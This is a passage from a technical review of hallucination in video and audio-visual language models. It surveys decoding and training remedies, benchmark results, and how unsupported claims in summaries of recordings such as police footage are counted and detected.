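Zhang and colleagues made the degraded version by removing most of the frames. This raised the accuracy of three open models on yes/no questions by 2.0 to 3.2 points, for instance from 64.8% to 67.5% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

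Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, proposed a more targeted way to degrade the video. It works on the grid of numbers into which the model converts the frames:

1. The software measures attention at the point where the answer is about to begin, that is, how much weight the model gives there to the video and how much to the text.
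2. It calculates which small changes to the grid would most reduce the weight on the video.
3. It makes those changes in several steps, within a fixed limit so that the grid stays close to the original.
4. It uses the altered grid as the degraded version in the formula above and discards any word that was already very unlikely on the full video.

The altered grid is thus a version of the video that the model largely disregards, so what the model writes from it comes mostly from the prior. The researchers tested the method on four models from 2023 to 2025, with a score for EventHallusion that combines questions and descriptions:

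| Model | Unmodified | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 40.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 23.4% | 35.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 32.9% | 52.2% |

The gain was smallest for the strongest Qwen model, for which an older method that plays the frames backwards did slightly better (52.7%). On another benchmark, VideoHallucer, the new method raised the scores of three of the models by 1.3 to 4.0 points and slightly lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Video's. The new method took roughly four to six times as long per answer in the timed tests, and it requires access to the model's internal computations, which online model services do not usually provide.

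#### Training on the same scene with a different action

Another approach is to train the model on examples it cannot get right from its prior alone. If someone is cooking in ninety of the hundred kitchen videos in a training set, a model can do well by writing "cooking" for every kitchen. Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, removed this shortcut by generating several videos of the same scene. They started from one frame of a real video and had a language model propose different plausible next actions. An image editor then drew how each action would end, and a video generator filled in about three seconds of movement between the two images. The resulting clips show the same room, person and objects, and differ only in the action.

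From these clips the researchers built 26,167 training pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred option relative to a rejected one. In 30% of the pairs, the model learns to prefer a true answer to a false one about the same video. The other 70% use one answer with two videos, and the model learns to give that answer a higher probability with the matching video than with a video of another action. A model that ignores the video would give the answer the same probability both times, so it can't do well on these pairs.

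On *CounterVid*'s own test, average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 53.8% to 74.0% for InternVL3 9B, both from 2025. The gains on EventHallusion were smaller, from 70.1% to 72.5% and from 64.6% to 73.7%. (*CounterVid* scores the benchmark differently from Cai and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

The generated videos may not account for all of the improvement. When Poppi and colleagues trained only on pairs of true and false answers, the two models scored 72.7% and 73.5% on EventHallusion, practically the same as with the full method. Comparing videos had a clearer effect on accuracy about the order of events. When Qwen2.5-VL 7B had to list actions in sequence, its accuracy was 16.5% before training, 37.1% after training on answers alone and 43.8% after the full method. The training also lowered InternVL3's score on a test of matching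 captions to videos from 76.7% to 69.5%. Human reviewers judged 87.8% of the labels correct in a sample of 300 pairs, so some of the training data was mislabeled.

### Attaching a real detail to the wrong event

In a long video, a model can identify every object and action correctly and still combine them wrongly. *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news broadcast in which the presenter holds papers during one item and a later item concerns Starbucks. The model answers that the presenter was holding a Starbucks cup. In their survey, Huang and colleagues separate distorted from fabricated content, and they class this as distortion because the frames contain the evidence.

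An error that misplaces something real is harder for a reviewer to catch than a pure invention. If a summary of a house search puts a knife in a man's hand at minute 3, and the camera recorded a knife in a kitchen drawer at minute 20, a reviewer who looks for a knife in the footage will find one. The claim is still contradicted if the recording shows the man's hands empty at minute 3.

To measure the problem, Lu and colleagues used 200 YouTube videos, averaging about 11 minutes, that each contain several separate events on one topic. For each selected event they wrote a true caption and two false ones. In a basketball video, for instance, the true caption says that LeBron James dribbled past Marreese Speights. One false caption replaces Speights with Shaun Livingston, who appears in another event in the same video, and the other replaces him with Kevin Durant, who appears in none. Poor vision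 or a strong prior could lead a model to accept either false caption, but only misassignment gives it an extra reason to accept Livingston. The researchers therefore estimate the share of failures due to misassignment as

(*A*_out − *A*_in) / (1 − *A*_in)

where *A*_in is the model's accuracy when the false detail comes from elsewhere in the video, and *A*_out its accuracy when the detail comes from outside. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 14.4% and 22.0%, which gives a share of about 9%.

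That was the highest share among the 14 open models, and for several it was close to zero. Misassignment does happen, but by this measure it accounts for a small part of the errors. The measure is also unreliable because the models did so badly overall. A model gets credit only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the false one, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Only four of the 16 models did better than that, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had drafted the captions that the annotators then corrected. GPT-4o (November 2024 version) scored 8.7%.

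Misassignment grew with the number of events in a video but not with the video's length. It was most common for details that change quickly, such as colours and positions. Giving most models more frames raised their overall accuracy but also the share of their errors due to misassignment, presumably because they had more details to mix up.

*Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models* (Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models mix events from a video with the advertisements that interrupt it. One mixed question was whether Neil deGrasse Tyson was eating McDonald's food, when only the advertisement showed any. Control questions were about food that appeared nowhere in the video. On YouTube videos with real sponsored segments, 11 models wrongly answered yes to an average of 30.2% of the mixed questions and 12.4% of the control questions.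 People made neither error on a smaller sample. Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, answered yes to 7.3% of the mixed questions and 0.7% of the controls. Qwen3-VL 8B answered yes to only 1.3% of the mixed questions, but it also answered no about 36.7% of the things the videos did show, so its low error rate partly reflects a tendency to answer no. An agent built on GPT-5.5 answered yes to 4.0% of the mixed questions and answered no about only 5.4% of what the videos showed. Giving Qwen3.5 9B more frames, up to 256, did not reduce the mixing.

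#### Position encoding and preference training

If the problem is linking details to moments, a better record of when each frame occurred might help. A model keeps this record through position encoding, which adds information about time and place to the numbers representing each part of a frame. Lu and colleagues compared four kinds of encoding in versions of Qwen2-VL (2024). The misassignment share was 1.82% with standard encoding and 0.88% with VideoRoPE, an encoding designed for video.

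All the versions failed almost every question. Of 1,600 pairs of each type, the standard version got 15 right when the false detail came from inside the video and 44 when it came from outside, while VideoRoPE got 19 and 33. The gap between the two types roughly halved, but mostly because VideoRoPE did worse on details from outside the video, so this is hardly evidence that the encoding works.

Preference training gave a somewhat firmer result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of captions from videos outside the test. Each pair had a true caption and one with a detail from another event in the same video. The misassignment share fell from 8.3% to 6.0%, which is the 27.7% reduction reported in the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *ELV-Halluc*. Overall accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 16.2%, so the training changed the mix of errors more than their number.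 Training on false details from outside the video slightly increased the misassignment share, to 8.6%, so a model can learn to reject things that are absent from a video without learning when the things in it occurred.

### Why no remedy recovers a missing frame

Contrastive decoding, preference training and position encoding change how a model turns its input into words, but they don't add to the input. Suppose two recordings differ only between the sampled frames. In one, a man shoves another, and in the other, the second man slips. In both cases, the model receives a frame of two men standing and then a frame with one of them on the ground. Because the input is identical, the model gives each possible answer the same probability for both recordings. Better training may improve the guess on average if shoves are more common than slips, but it can't help the model tell these two recordings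 apart.

The surrounding frames support the claim that the man went from standing to lying down, so a careful summary can include it. The summary can't give the cause unless another frame or the sound contains evidence of it.

Cao and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of videos in which the same two short actions occur in opposite orders. They asked nine open models which action came first, while stating one of the two answers as fact. When the 16 sampled frames missed both actions, every model agreed with the statement exactly as often when it was false as when it was true. Eight of the nine agreed between 83% and 98% of the time. Adding the time of each frame did not help, because none of the frames showed either action.

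When the frames showed both actions, five of the models could tell the order if nobody suggested an answer. Four of those five still accepted a false statement at least 82% of the time. InternVL3 8B was the exception, accepting 77% of true statements and 26% of false ones. Training a model to agree with its user less readily might help the other four, since their frames contain the evidence and they give it too little weight. A model whose frames missed the actions would only start rejecting true statements instead of accepting false ones.

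The remaining options are to take more frames or to decline to answer. To decide when a model should do either, Cao and colleagues gave it the frames once in order and once reversed. Its answer should flip if it is based on the frames and stay the same if it is based on the prior. If the two answers differed too little, the software sampled frames more densely, and if that didn't help, it abstained. The five models that could tell the order answered between 47% and 85% of the questions this way, and 92% to 100% of those answers were correct. With a single set of frames and no option to abstain, they had been right 52% to 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The test works only for questions about order, and it can't detect when a model has the evidence but defers to the user.

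Choosing frames more cleverly also has risks. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash a few frames around every event in simple animations. On a task with a bouncing ball, the share of exactly correct counts rose from 19.5% to 68.6%. On a task in which the model had to follow changes from one state to another, it fell from 36.8% to 6.3%, apparently because the model no longer had the frames that showed each state continuing. Cao and colleagues also warn that when software selects frames according to the user's request, a false claim in the request can lead it to choose frames that seem to support the claim. For example, an officer who asks for a summary of "the moment he attacked me" could get one based on frames chosen to fit that description.

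Denser sampling also cannot recover an event the camera did not record. In the example of the damaged car, extra frames from the minute and a half when the lens was covered would show only the officer's jacket. The only trace of what the man did is a clank on the soundtrack.

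## How models infer sounds from pictures and pictures from sounds

A model that takes in both audio and video can fill a gap in one with whatever usually accompanies the other. The summary of the visit about the damaged car reports the officer introducing himself during a stretch with no sound, and says that a clank recorded while the lens was covered was a man putting down a metal bar. Most of the research concerns sounds inferred from pictures, and the leading models of 2026 still describe sounds that aren't there in most silenced clips.

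### How a model joins the two streams

An audio-visual model has a separate encoder for each stream. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, describe the usual design. One encoder cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The other does the same with patches of the sound's spectrogram. Small trained networks called adapters then convert both sets of vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, so that it receives a single sequence:

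*E* = [*E*_V, *E*_A, *E*_t]

Here *E*_V stands for the picture, *E*_A for the sound and *E*_t for the words of the request. This design doesn't require a word like "thud" to come from the sound vectors, so a picture of a man falling can make "thud" probable by itself.

Ordinary videos reward this shortcut during training, because a fall nearly always comes with a thud.

Pictures also have an advantage from training, because many audio-visual models extend models that took only pictures and text, or learn from data in which pictures predominate. To measure how much of the older behaviour survives, Selvakumar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the sounds in video clips and checked, word by word, what the picture-only model Qwen2.5-VL would have written next. For words about sounds, the picture-only model's first choice was the same 66% of the time, and its top three choices included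 the word 85% of the time. However, the sound matched the picture in half of the clips, so a good guess from the picture and an accurate report of the sound would often use the same words. The results are consistent with the bias coming from training, but don't prove it.

### Reports of sounds that are not on the recording

The simplest test is to remove the sound and ask a model to describe it. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, using amateur videos of falls, crashes and breakages, which create a strong expectation of noise. They made three altered versions of the videos: one with a silent soundtrack, one with the soundtrack of a different video, and one with its own soundtrack moved about two seconds earlier or later. Another language model then classified the answers.

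| Model | Original sound: reported it | Silent: said so | Swapped: noted the mismatch | Shifted: gave the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 46.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 4.9% | 13.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 66.2% | 4.2% | 19.9% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 1.4% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7% | 54.9% | 15.5% | 20.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3% | 2.1% | 15.3% | 9.9% |

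Gemini 3.1 Pro reported sound in every clip that had it, and failed to recognize the silence in 86.6% of silent clips. Its report of a sound is therefore very weak evidence that there was one.

The test somewhat overstates the problem because its prompt, "Describe the audio you hear in this video", implies that there is something to hear, and its classifier counted vague answers as failures. But a request to summarize a recording has much the same implication. The reported rate of invented sound, above 63% for every model, is inconsistent with Ming-Omni's 54.9% success rate.

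The results for swapped soundtracks are harder to interpret because Wen and colleagues asked the models to describe the video and audio, but not whether the two matched. A model would have failed if it accurately described the substitute sound without mentioning the mismatch, even though that is what a summary should do.

The shifted soundtracks show how little some models compare sound and picture. Qwen3-Omni called all the original clips synchronized, but it also called 98% of the shifted clips synchronized, so its perfect score on the originals is misleading. GPT-5.5 received only frames because the interface accepted no sound with video, yet it wrote that an impact sound lined up with a man's fall and estimated any offset at under about 0.2 seconds.

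Training can reduce these errors, but apparently each kind needs its own examples. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on about 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers, many of them about shifted soundtracks. Its accuracy on timing rose from 34.3% to 83.1%, and from 36.8% to 56.4% on a separate set of videos, with little change on general video tests. This training barely helped with silent or swapped soundtracks until the researchers added examples of those too. The average gain across all three tests was then 28 percentage points.

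#### Cameras that people wear

Footage from a worn camera is closer to police video, and its picture is often shaky or blocked, which makes the sound more valuable. For *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding*, Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about the sounds in 300 such clips. They separated foreground sounds, which the wearer's actions cause, from background sounds such as wind or music. Some questions were about sounds on the recording, and others were about plausible sounds that were absent, such as hissing in a kitchen where nobody was frying anything.

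Qwen2.5-Omni, the best of the four models, wrongly answered 72.7% of questions about absent foreground sounds and 60.5% of questions about absent background sounds. When the sounds were present, its error rates were 43.8% for foreground and 36.6% for background. The other three models had error rates of roughly 80% for absent foreground sounds and 70% to 80% for absent background sounds. Seth and colleagues suggest that foreground sounds are harder because the models rely on the camera wearer's visible actions. Given body camera footage of a hand raised in front of a door, a model could write "the officer knocked" whether or not the microphone picked up a knock.

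In one example of this reliance on pictures, VideoLLaMA2 received a clip showing digging tools, first without its sound and then with it. Both times the model reported the sound of digging, which was not on the soundtrack, and the second time it also reported a barking dog. The researchers describe such pairs of answers as nearly identical and use this case as an illustration, but they do not report how often this happens.

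The error rates call for some caution, partly because many of the questions took the form "Where is the music coming from?", which encourages a model to invent a source. The list of sounds in each clip also started as captions from Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the models tested. Human reviewers removed redundant and badly formed questions, but if a caption left out a real sound, a model that correctly reported it could be marked as inventing it.

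### Blocking one stream inside the model

A model might report the wrong sound because it failed to detect the right one, or because it detected it but gave more weight to the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes with 500 short clips. Half had their own soundtracks, and half had soundtracks chosen to be as unlike the picture as possible. Another language model scored each description of the sound against human-written captions. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni scored 60% on the matched clips and 23% on the mismatched ones. In one mismatched clip, a helicopter flew over a city while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. The model mentioned the child, but it also described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct".

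The model had nevertheless encoded many of the right sounds. The researchers translated each layer's representation of the soundtrack into the nearest words and found terms such as "keyboard" and "horse", sometimes in Chinese. By this measure, 61.4% of the sound information was present inside the model. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 23% for its descriptions, because that score also penalizes invented sounds.

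Next, they prevented the words of the answer from drawing on the picture vectors in nine neighbouring layers, then repeated the experiment with the sound vectors instead. On mismatched clips, blocking the picture in the late layers improved the description of the sound by roughly half. This is direct evidence of interference, since the model received no new information about the sound.

Blocking the sound on matched clips lowered the score of the model's sound descriptions by only about 10%, because the picture supplied most of the same words. On ordinary videos, a good description of the sound is therefore weak evidence that the model used the soundtrack.

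VideoLLaMA 2.1 showed the same interference, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 showed a weaker form of it. All of these models are open and somewhat old, and most of the sounds were not speech.

### Sights inferred from sounds

In the same experiments, sound had little effect on descriptions of the picture. When Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the sound, these descriptions stayed as accurate as before, even for clips with an unrelated soundtrack.

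Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, found a similar asymmetry when they asked three models about either the sound or the picture and replaced the other. An unrelated picture changed 26.3% of the models' answers about sounds, while an unrelated soundtrack changed 7.7% of their answers about sights.

Other tests show a smaller difference. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) has 1,136 questions about whether something heard is also visible, and 2,290 about whether a visible object is making a sound. The three models that Ra and colleagues tested answered about 80% of the questions about sights correctly and 73% to 77% of those about sounds. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (CMM, 2024) attributes such errors to relying too heavily on one stream and to false associations between streams. On its questions, two of the three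 models scored 10 to 15 points higher when the sound was misleading than when the picture was. The third, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, was misled almost as often by sound as by pictures, scoring 71.5% and 69.5% respectively.

Speech is a more serious source of invented visual details, because people talk about things that are not in front of them. *SVHalluc* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,405 questions about narrated cooking videos. Some questions combined an action the narrator mentioned with an object on the screen, or an action on the screen with an object the narrator mentioned, and asked whether that event was visible. Qwen3-Omni answered yes for about half of these false events. Its overall accuracy on this task rose from 74.3% to 87.1% when the researchers removed the sound.

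Timing was harder still. Qwen3-Omni almost always said yes when asked whether the event being described was happening at that moment, and it scored 51.1%, no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.2% on the same question, but only 53.9% when it had to choose between past, present and future, where guessing would give 33.3%. Adding a written transcript lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 61.8% to 49.7% when the question was which action the video showed during a remark about a different moment. Witnesses mostly describe the past, so if a woman on her doorstep says "he hit the window with a bar", a summary could wrongly report that the camera recorded the blow during the visit.

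When Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the picture on clips whose sound and picture matched, the model's description of what was visible lost only about 10% of its score, because the model described the scene from its sounds. On mismatched clips, the loss was about 40%. Likewise, when the officer's jacket covers the lens, the model has only a clank to work from.

Models therefore seem to infer sights from sounds less often than sounds from sights when the picture is clear and the sound is not speech. There is too little evidence to say whether this holds in other conditions. Wen and colleagues altered only soundtracks, Seth and colleagues asked only about sounds, and none of these studies covered the lens during a longer recording and counted the events that a summary then described as seen.

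### Giving more weight to the relevant stream

Since the model often has the right information and underuses it, software can try to strengthen that information. Relevant Evidence Decoding, the method that Ra and colleagues propose, is a form of contrastive decoding, like the methods that subtract a video model's prior. It measures how much a stream supports an answer by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for sound is:

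PMI = log *p*(answer | audio, question) − log *p*(answer | question)

The second term subtracts the support the answer already had from the question alone. Suppose someone asks whether a bang is audible in a clip of a man slamming a door, and the soundtrack is silent. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.2 from the question alone and 0.8 when the silent soundtrack is added. The PMI of "no" is log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4, or about 1.39. The probability of "yes" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so its PMI is about −1.39.

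The software first has the model read the question without the recording and decide what kind of evidence it requires. It then starts from the model's usual score, based on both streams, and adds a correction:

- For a question about sound, it adds the PMI of the sound in full and nothing for the picture.
- For a question about sights, it adds only the PMI of the picture.
- For a question that needs separate facts from both, it adds both values.
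- For a question about whether sound and picture match, it adds the part of their joint PMI that the two separate values do not explain.
- For a question that needs neither, it adds nothing.

In the example, suppose that the picture of the slamming door leaves "no" at only 0.4 when the model uses both streams. The corrected score for "no" is log 0.4 + 1.39 = 0.47, and for "yes" it is log 0.6 − 1.39 = −1.90. Converted back into probabilities, "no" rises to 91%. (The full method also subtracts average scores, estimated from 100 sample questions, to offset a model's general leaning towards particular answers.)

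The method improved average accuracy for all three models on all three tests:

| Model | CMM | AVHBench | SVHalluc |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 7B | 82.8% → 85.6% | 71.6% → 75.3% | 53.3% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 83.3% → 86.2% | 72.2% → 78.5% | 56.7% → 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 82.2% → 89.2% | 76.2% → 81.9% | 60.5% → 63.4% |

The gains were largest where the audio misled the model about the video, or the video about the audio. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's score rose from 69.5% to 86.0% on CMM's questions with a misleading picture, but stayed at 44.9% on SVHalluc's questions about timing. The average wait for the first word of an answer was 1.5 times as long as usual, compared with 2.6 times for the strongest competing method.

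Much of the benefit comes from choosing the right stream. When Ra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni 7B only the stream or streams that each question required, it scored 81.7% on AVHBench and 88.3% on CMM, nearly as high as with the full method. This approach doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it may not help every model. Selvakumar and colleagues report that removing the picture slightly lowered accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sounds, from 75.6% to 73.0%.

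Ra and colleagues tested only answers to questions, not long descriptions. "Summarize this recording" calls for both the sound and the picture, so the software would presumably strengthen both throughout the summary, even though "a bang" needs only the sound and "a green coat" only the picture. To benefit fully, a summarizer would have to turn each claim into a separate question.

### What "a loud bang was heard" may rest on

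When a summary says that a door slammed with a bang, readers assume that a microphone picked up the sound or that somebody present heard it. An audio-visual model may write this based only on a picture of a slamming door. If the microphone was working and the soundtrack is quiet at that moment, the recording contradicts the claim. If the camera was saving picture without sound, the claim is extrinsic, meaning that the recording neither supports nor contradicts it, and it could be true.

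As with the officer's introduction, a sentence like this can appear to corroborate one side of a dispute. If people disagree about whether a man slammed a door and the picture is ambiguous, readers will count a reported bang as a second piece of evidence, even though the model inferred it from that same picture.

An easy check is to have the model list the sounds from the soundtrack alone and compare the list with the summary. If the summary says a man slammed a door but the list doesn't include a bang, someone should play that moment back. Even if the bang is listed, the soundtrack shows only that there was a bang, and it takes the picture or a witness to support the claim that the man slammed the door.

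## How unsupported statements are counted and detected

Comparing one summary with a list of the sounds on the soundtrack can reveal an invented bang. To measure how often a model invents things, researchers need many recordings with known correct answers. A hospital or police department lacks these answers for its own recordings, so it needs a checker that can evaluate the claims in a summary nobody has examined.

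### Yes/no questions

In the simplest tests, the model answers questions. *VideoHallucer* (Yuxuan Wang, Yueqian Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each basic question with a misleading one. One pair is about a video on making beef tacos. The basic question is whether, based on the video, the cook should drain off the fat and move the meat to a bowl, and the answer is yes. The misleading question is whether the cook should fill the shells and top them with sour cream, cheese and lettuce. The answer is no because the video doesn't include that step, though people often make tacos that way.

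A pair counts only if the model answers both questions correctly, because a model that says yes to everything would otherwise score 50%. Video-LLaVA came close to doing that, with 95.1% of the basic questions right and 20.3% of the misleading ones. Its paired score was 17.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o had the best paired score on the project's 2024 leaderboard, at 53.3%, while people scored 85%. Cai and colleagues, who tested their contrastive method on this benchmark, used the same rule and weighted the benchmark's five categories of error equally.

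Questions that combine several details are harder. In *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Zha and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models and found that accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 9 points when a question combined details such as an object's colour, its movement and the camera's movement. People averaged 95%. Sentences in a summary usually combine details too, so accuracy on simple questions probably overstates a summarizer's accuracy.

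Even a good paired score is weak evidence about what a model writes unprompted. The question about tacos mentions the doubtful step, so the model only has to check it, whereas a model writing a summary has to avoid adding the step itself. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, give the example of LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which correctly answered that a clip contained one chameleon but mentioned two when it described the clip. On EventHallusion, GPT-4o also did far better on the yes/no questions than in its descriptions.

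A fixed set of questions also covers only the errors its writers thought of, and a model can answer some of the questions without the video. When Rawal and colleagues gave GPT-4o a subset of the VideoHallucer questions as text alone, it got 32.5% of the pairs right, and 61.3% in one category, entirely from its prior. *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) examined three newer video systems and found that 42% to 65% of the correct answers could lack support in the video.

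### Degraded and misleading evidence

Most tests use clean video, unlike many police recordings. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, wrote or collected 9,800 questions and tested 14 models on both the original videos and altered ones. Some alterations made the picture worse, through noise, blur or compression. Others added misleading captions or garbled, badly timed subtitles. The right answer stayed the same in all these cases, so the researchers measured how often a model kept it:

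resist rate = (questions answered correctly before and after the change) / (questions answered correctly before)

For questions that depend on the order of events, they also shuffled or reversed the frames. This destroys the evidence for the original answer, so here the model should change its answer, and the score is the share of correct answers that it abandons. The table gives results for questions about what the videos show:

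| Model | Correct on clean video | Kept with visual noise | Kept with misleading captions | Kept with garbled subtitles | Changed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4% | 85.9% | 91.4% | 96.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 80.1% | 82.3% | 95.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60.2% | 83.6% | 71.8% | 97.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53.1% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 97.3% | 23.0% |

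Garbled subtitles did little harm, but plausible false captions were the most damaging change for nine of the twelve open models. A plausible invented remark in a speech transcript could mislead a summarizer in the same way. These captions were a worst case, though, because a language model wrote some of them to contradict the right answer.

After the frames were shuffled, GPT-5.1 still gave the same answer to almost two thirds of the questions about order that it had got right, so those answers can't have depended on the order. However, the score rewards any change of answer, even to another confident guess, and gives no special credit for saying that the order is unclear.

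Across the 14 models Yang and colleagues tested, accuracy on clean video correlated strongly with average reliability (r = 0.978), although models with similar accuracy sometimes differed on a particular alteration. This result is more reassuring than their warning in the abstract that accuracy on clean video does not reliably carry over to altered video.

### Scoring a free description

Rawal and colleagues avoided questions altogether. They asked 23 models to describe 500 clips in detail and compared each result with a human description, which averaged 477 words for a clip of about 26 seconds. The hallucination cost works as follows:

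1. GPT-4o reads both descriptions and classifies each of the model's sentences as a summary, a visual detail or an action.
2. It decides whether the human description entails the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined, and it notes which human sentence provides the evidence.
3. Every sentence that the human description does not entail costs 1. An entailed sentence costs nothing.
4. Each pair of entailed actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. The software searches for the matching between the two descriptions with the lowest total, so that one bad match does not make all the other actions look out of order.
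5. The software divides the total by the highest cost the description could have incurred.

For a description with *n* sentences, of which *d* are entailed actions, this gives

hallucination cost = 100 × total / [(*n* − *d*) + 0.1 × *d*(*d* − 1)/2]

The omission cost swaps the two descriptions, so each human sentence that the model's description does not entail now costs 1.

The resulting percentage can be higher than the share of sentences that lack support. Suppose that each of the ten claims about the damaged car is one sentence, and that a human description covers everything a careful person could confirm from the recording. Claims 2, 4, 7 and 9 each add 1 to the cost. The other six describe actions in the right order, so the highest possible cost is 4 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.5. The hallucination cost is 4/5.5, or 73%, although only 40% of the sentences lack support. Correct actions reduce the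 denominator, so the costs are better for ranking models than for estimating how much of a summary is invented.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, 41%, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at about 44%. InternVL2 4B had the highest, at 80%. Most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's omission cost was about 60%.

Neither cost means much alone, since a summary can avoid false statements by leaving things out. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 45%, nearly matching GPT-4o, but its omission cost was 85%, apparently because it left out uncertain details. Lee and colleagues counted both omissions and inventions in their spliced videos for the same reason.

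All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. When Gong and colleagues ran five open systems on VideoHallucer and ARGUS in 2026, the hallucination costs on ARGUS ranged from 51% to 66% and the omission costs from 82% to 84%. The results also confirm that the two kinds of test measure different things, since a video agent called EVA had the lowest paired score on VideoHallucer (39.1%) but the second-best hallucination cost on ARGUS (53.1%).

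### When the reference description is incomplete

A sentence that the human description neither supports nor contradicts adds as much to the cost as one that it contradicts. If the person who described the visit about the damaged car had not mentioned the man in the green coat, claim 6 would count as a hallucination, even though the camera recorded him clearly. The cost would rise from 73% to 83% without any change in the summary.

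The effect can be large. Let *u* be the share of a model's claims that the recording really does not support, and *c* the share of its supported claims that the reference happens to mention. The measured rate of unsupported claims is then

*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)

With *u* at 5% and *c* at 80%, the measured rate is 24%, and nearly four fifths of the statements counted as invented are actually supported by the recording. A model that captures more of the recording can score worse, because it includes details that the human writer left out.

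Expert writers also leave out facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' notes from two public collections of medical consultations with the transcripts. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies, material or not. Clinicians can have good reasons to keep notes short, but short notes are a poor reference for grading other summaries.

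Annotators can avoid this problem by comparing the model's text with the video directly. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Munakata and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on one-sentence captions from two older models to build a dataset of 1,167 faulty captions. Annotators marked the exact words at fault, then corrected them by deleting or replacing as little as possible. Their two labels, "invented" and "contradictory", correspond to extrinsic and contradicted claims. For example, "in the school" is invented if the setting is unrecognizable, and "a man" is contradictory if the person is a girl.

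Models have difficulty locating such phrases. Nakada and colleagues trained five models on captions with errors inserted by a language model, then tested them on 500 of the human-marked captions. The best, VideoLLaMA3, scored 30.1% for marking exactly the right span and 45.6% for overlapping with it by at least one token. Before this training, it scored 1.3% and 2.1%, but it still classified 78.5% of all tokens correctly because most words in a caption are correct and it marked almost none. Every test caption contained an error, so the results don't show how often the trained model would mark words in an error-free caption.

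### Inside an automatic checker

An automatic checker usually splits a summary into claims, looks for evidence on each, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score or a warning.

The way a checker splits sentences into claims changes the unsupported share. In the invented example, "The officer gave her name and the reason for her visit" makes two claims, and counting them separately raises the share from 4 of 10 to 5 of 11. If the checker also splits "A man in a green coat came out of the house next door" into three claims, about the man, his coat and the house, the share falls to 5 of 13. Two published error rates are comparable only if the researchers split the text in much the same way.

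The search for evidence matters more in long recordings. Gong and colleagues tested three video systems on 2,522 questions about videos with a median length of 26 minutes, in which the relevant stretch typically lasted 10 seconds. The systems answered 47% to 49% correctly when given exactly that stretch, and 29% to 31% when given a random stretch of the same length. Removing or replacing half the frames within the right stretch changed accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points. When two of the systems chose a stretch themselves, they achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

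These systems answered questions rather than checking summaries, but a checker has to do the same search for every claim. Frames from the wrong moment did more harm than missing frames. A checker that finds a frame of a knife in the kitchen drawer at minute 20 may therefore approve a claim that the man held a knife at minute 3.

The judging step needs a rule about how much inference to allow, and a change in the reviewers' instructions can alter the error rate of the same medical notes severalfold. The verdict also depends on which part of the recording the checker receives. Many checkers use only a transcript, with these results for the ten claims:

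| What the checker receives | Supported | Contradicted | Neither | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 2, 7, 9 | 60% |
| An accurate transcript | 3, 8, 10 | 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 30% |
| A transcript with an invented "no" at 8:20 | 3, 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 | 40% |

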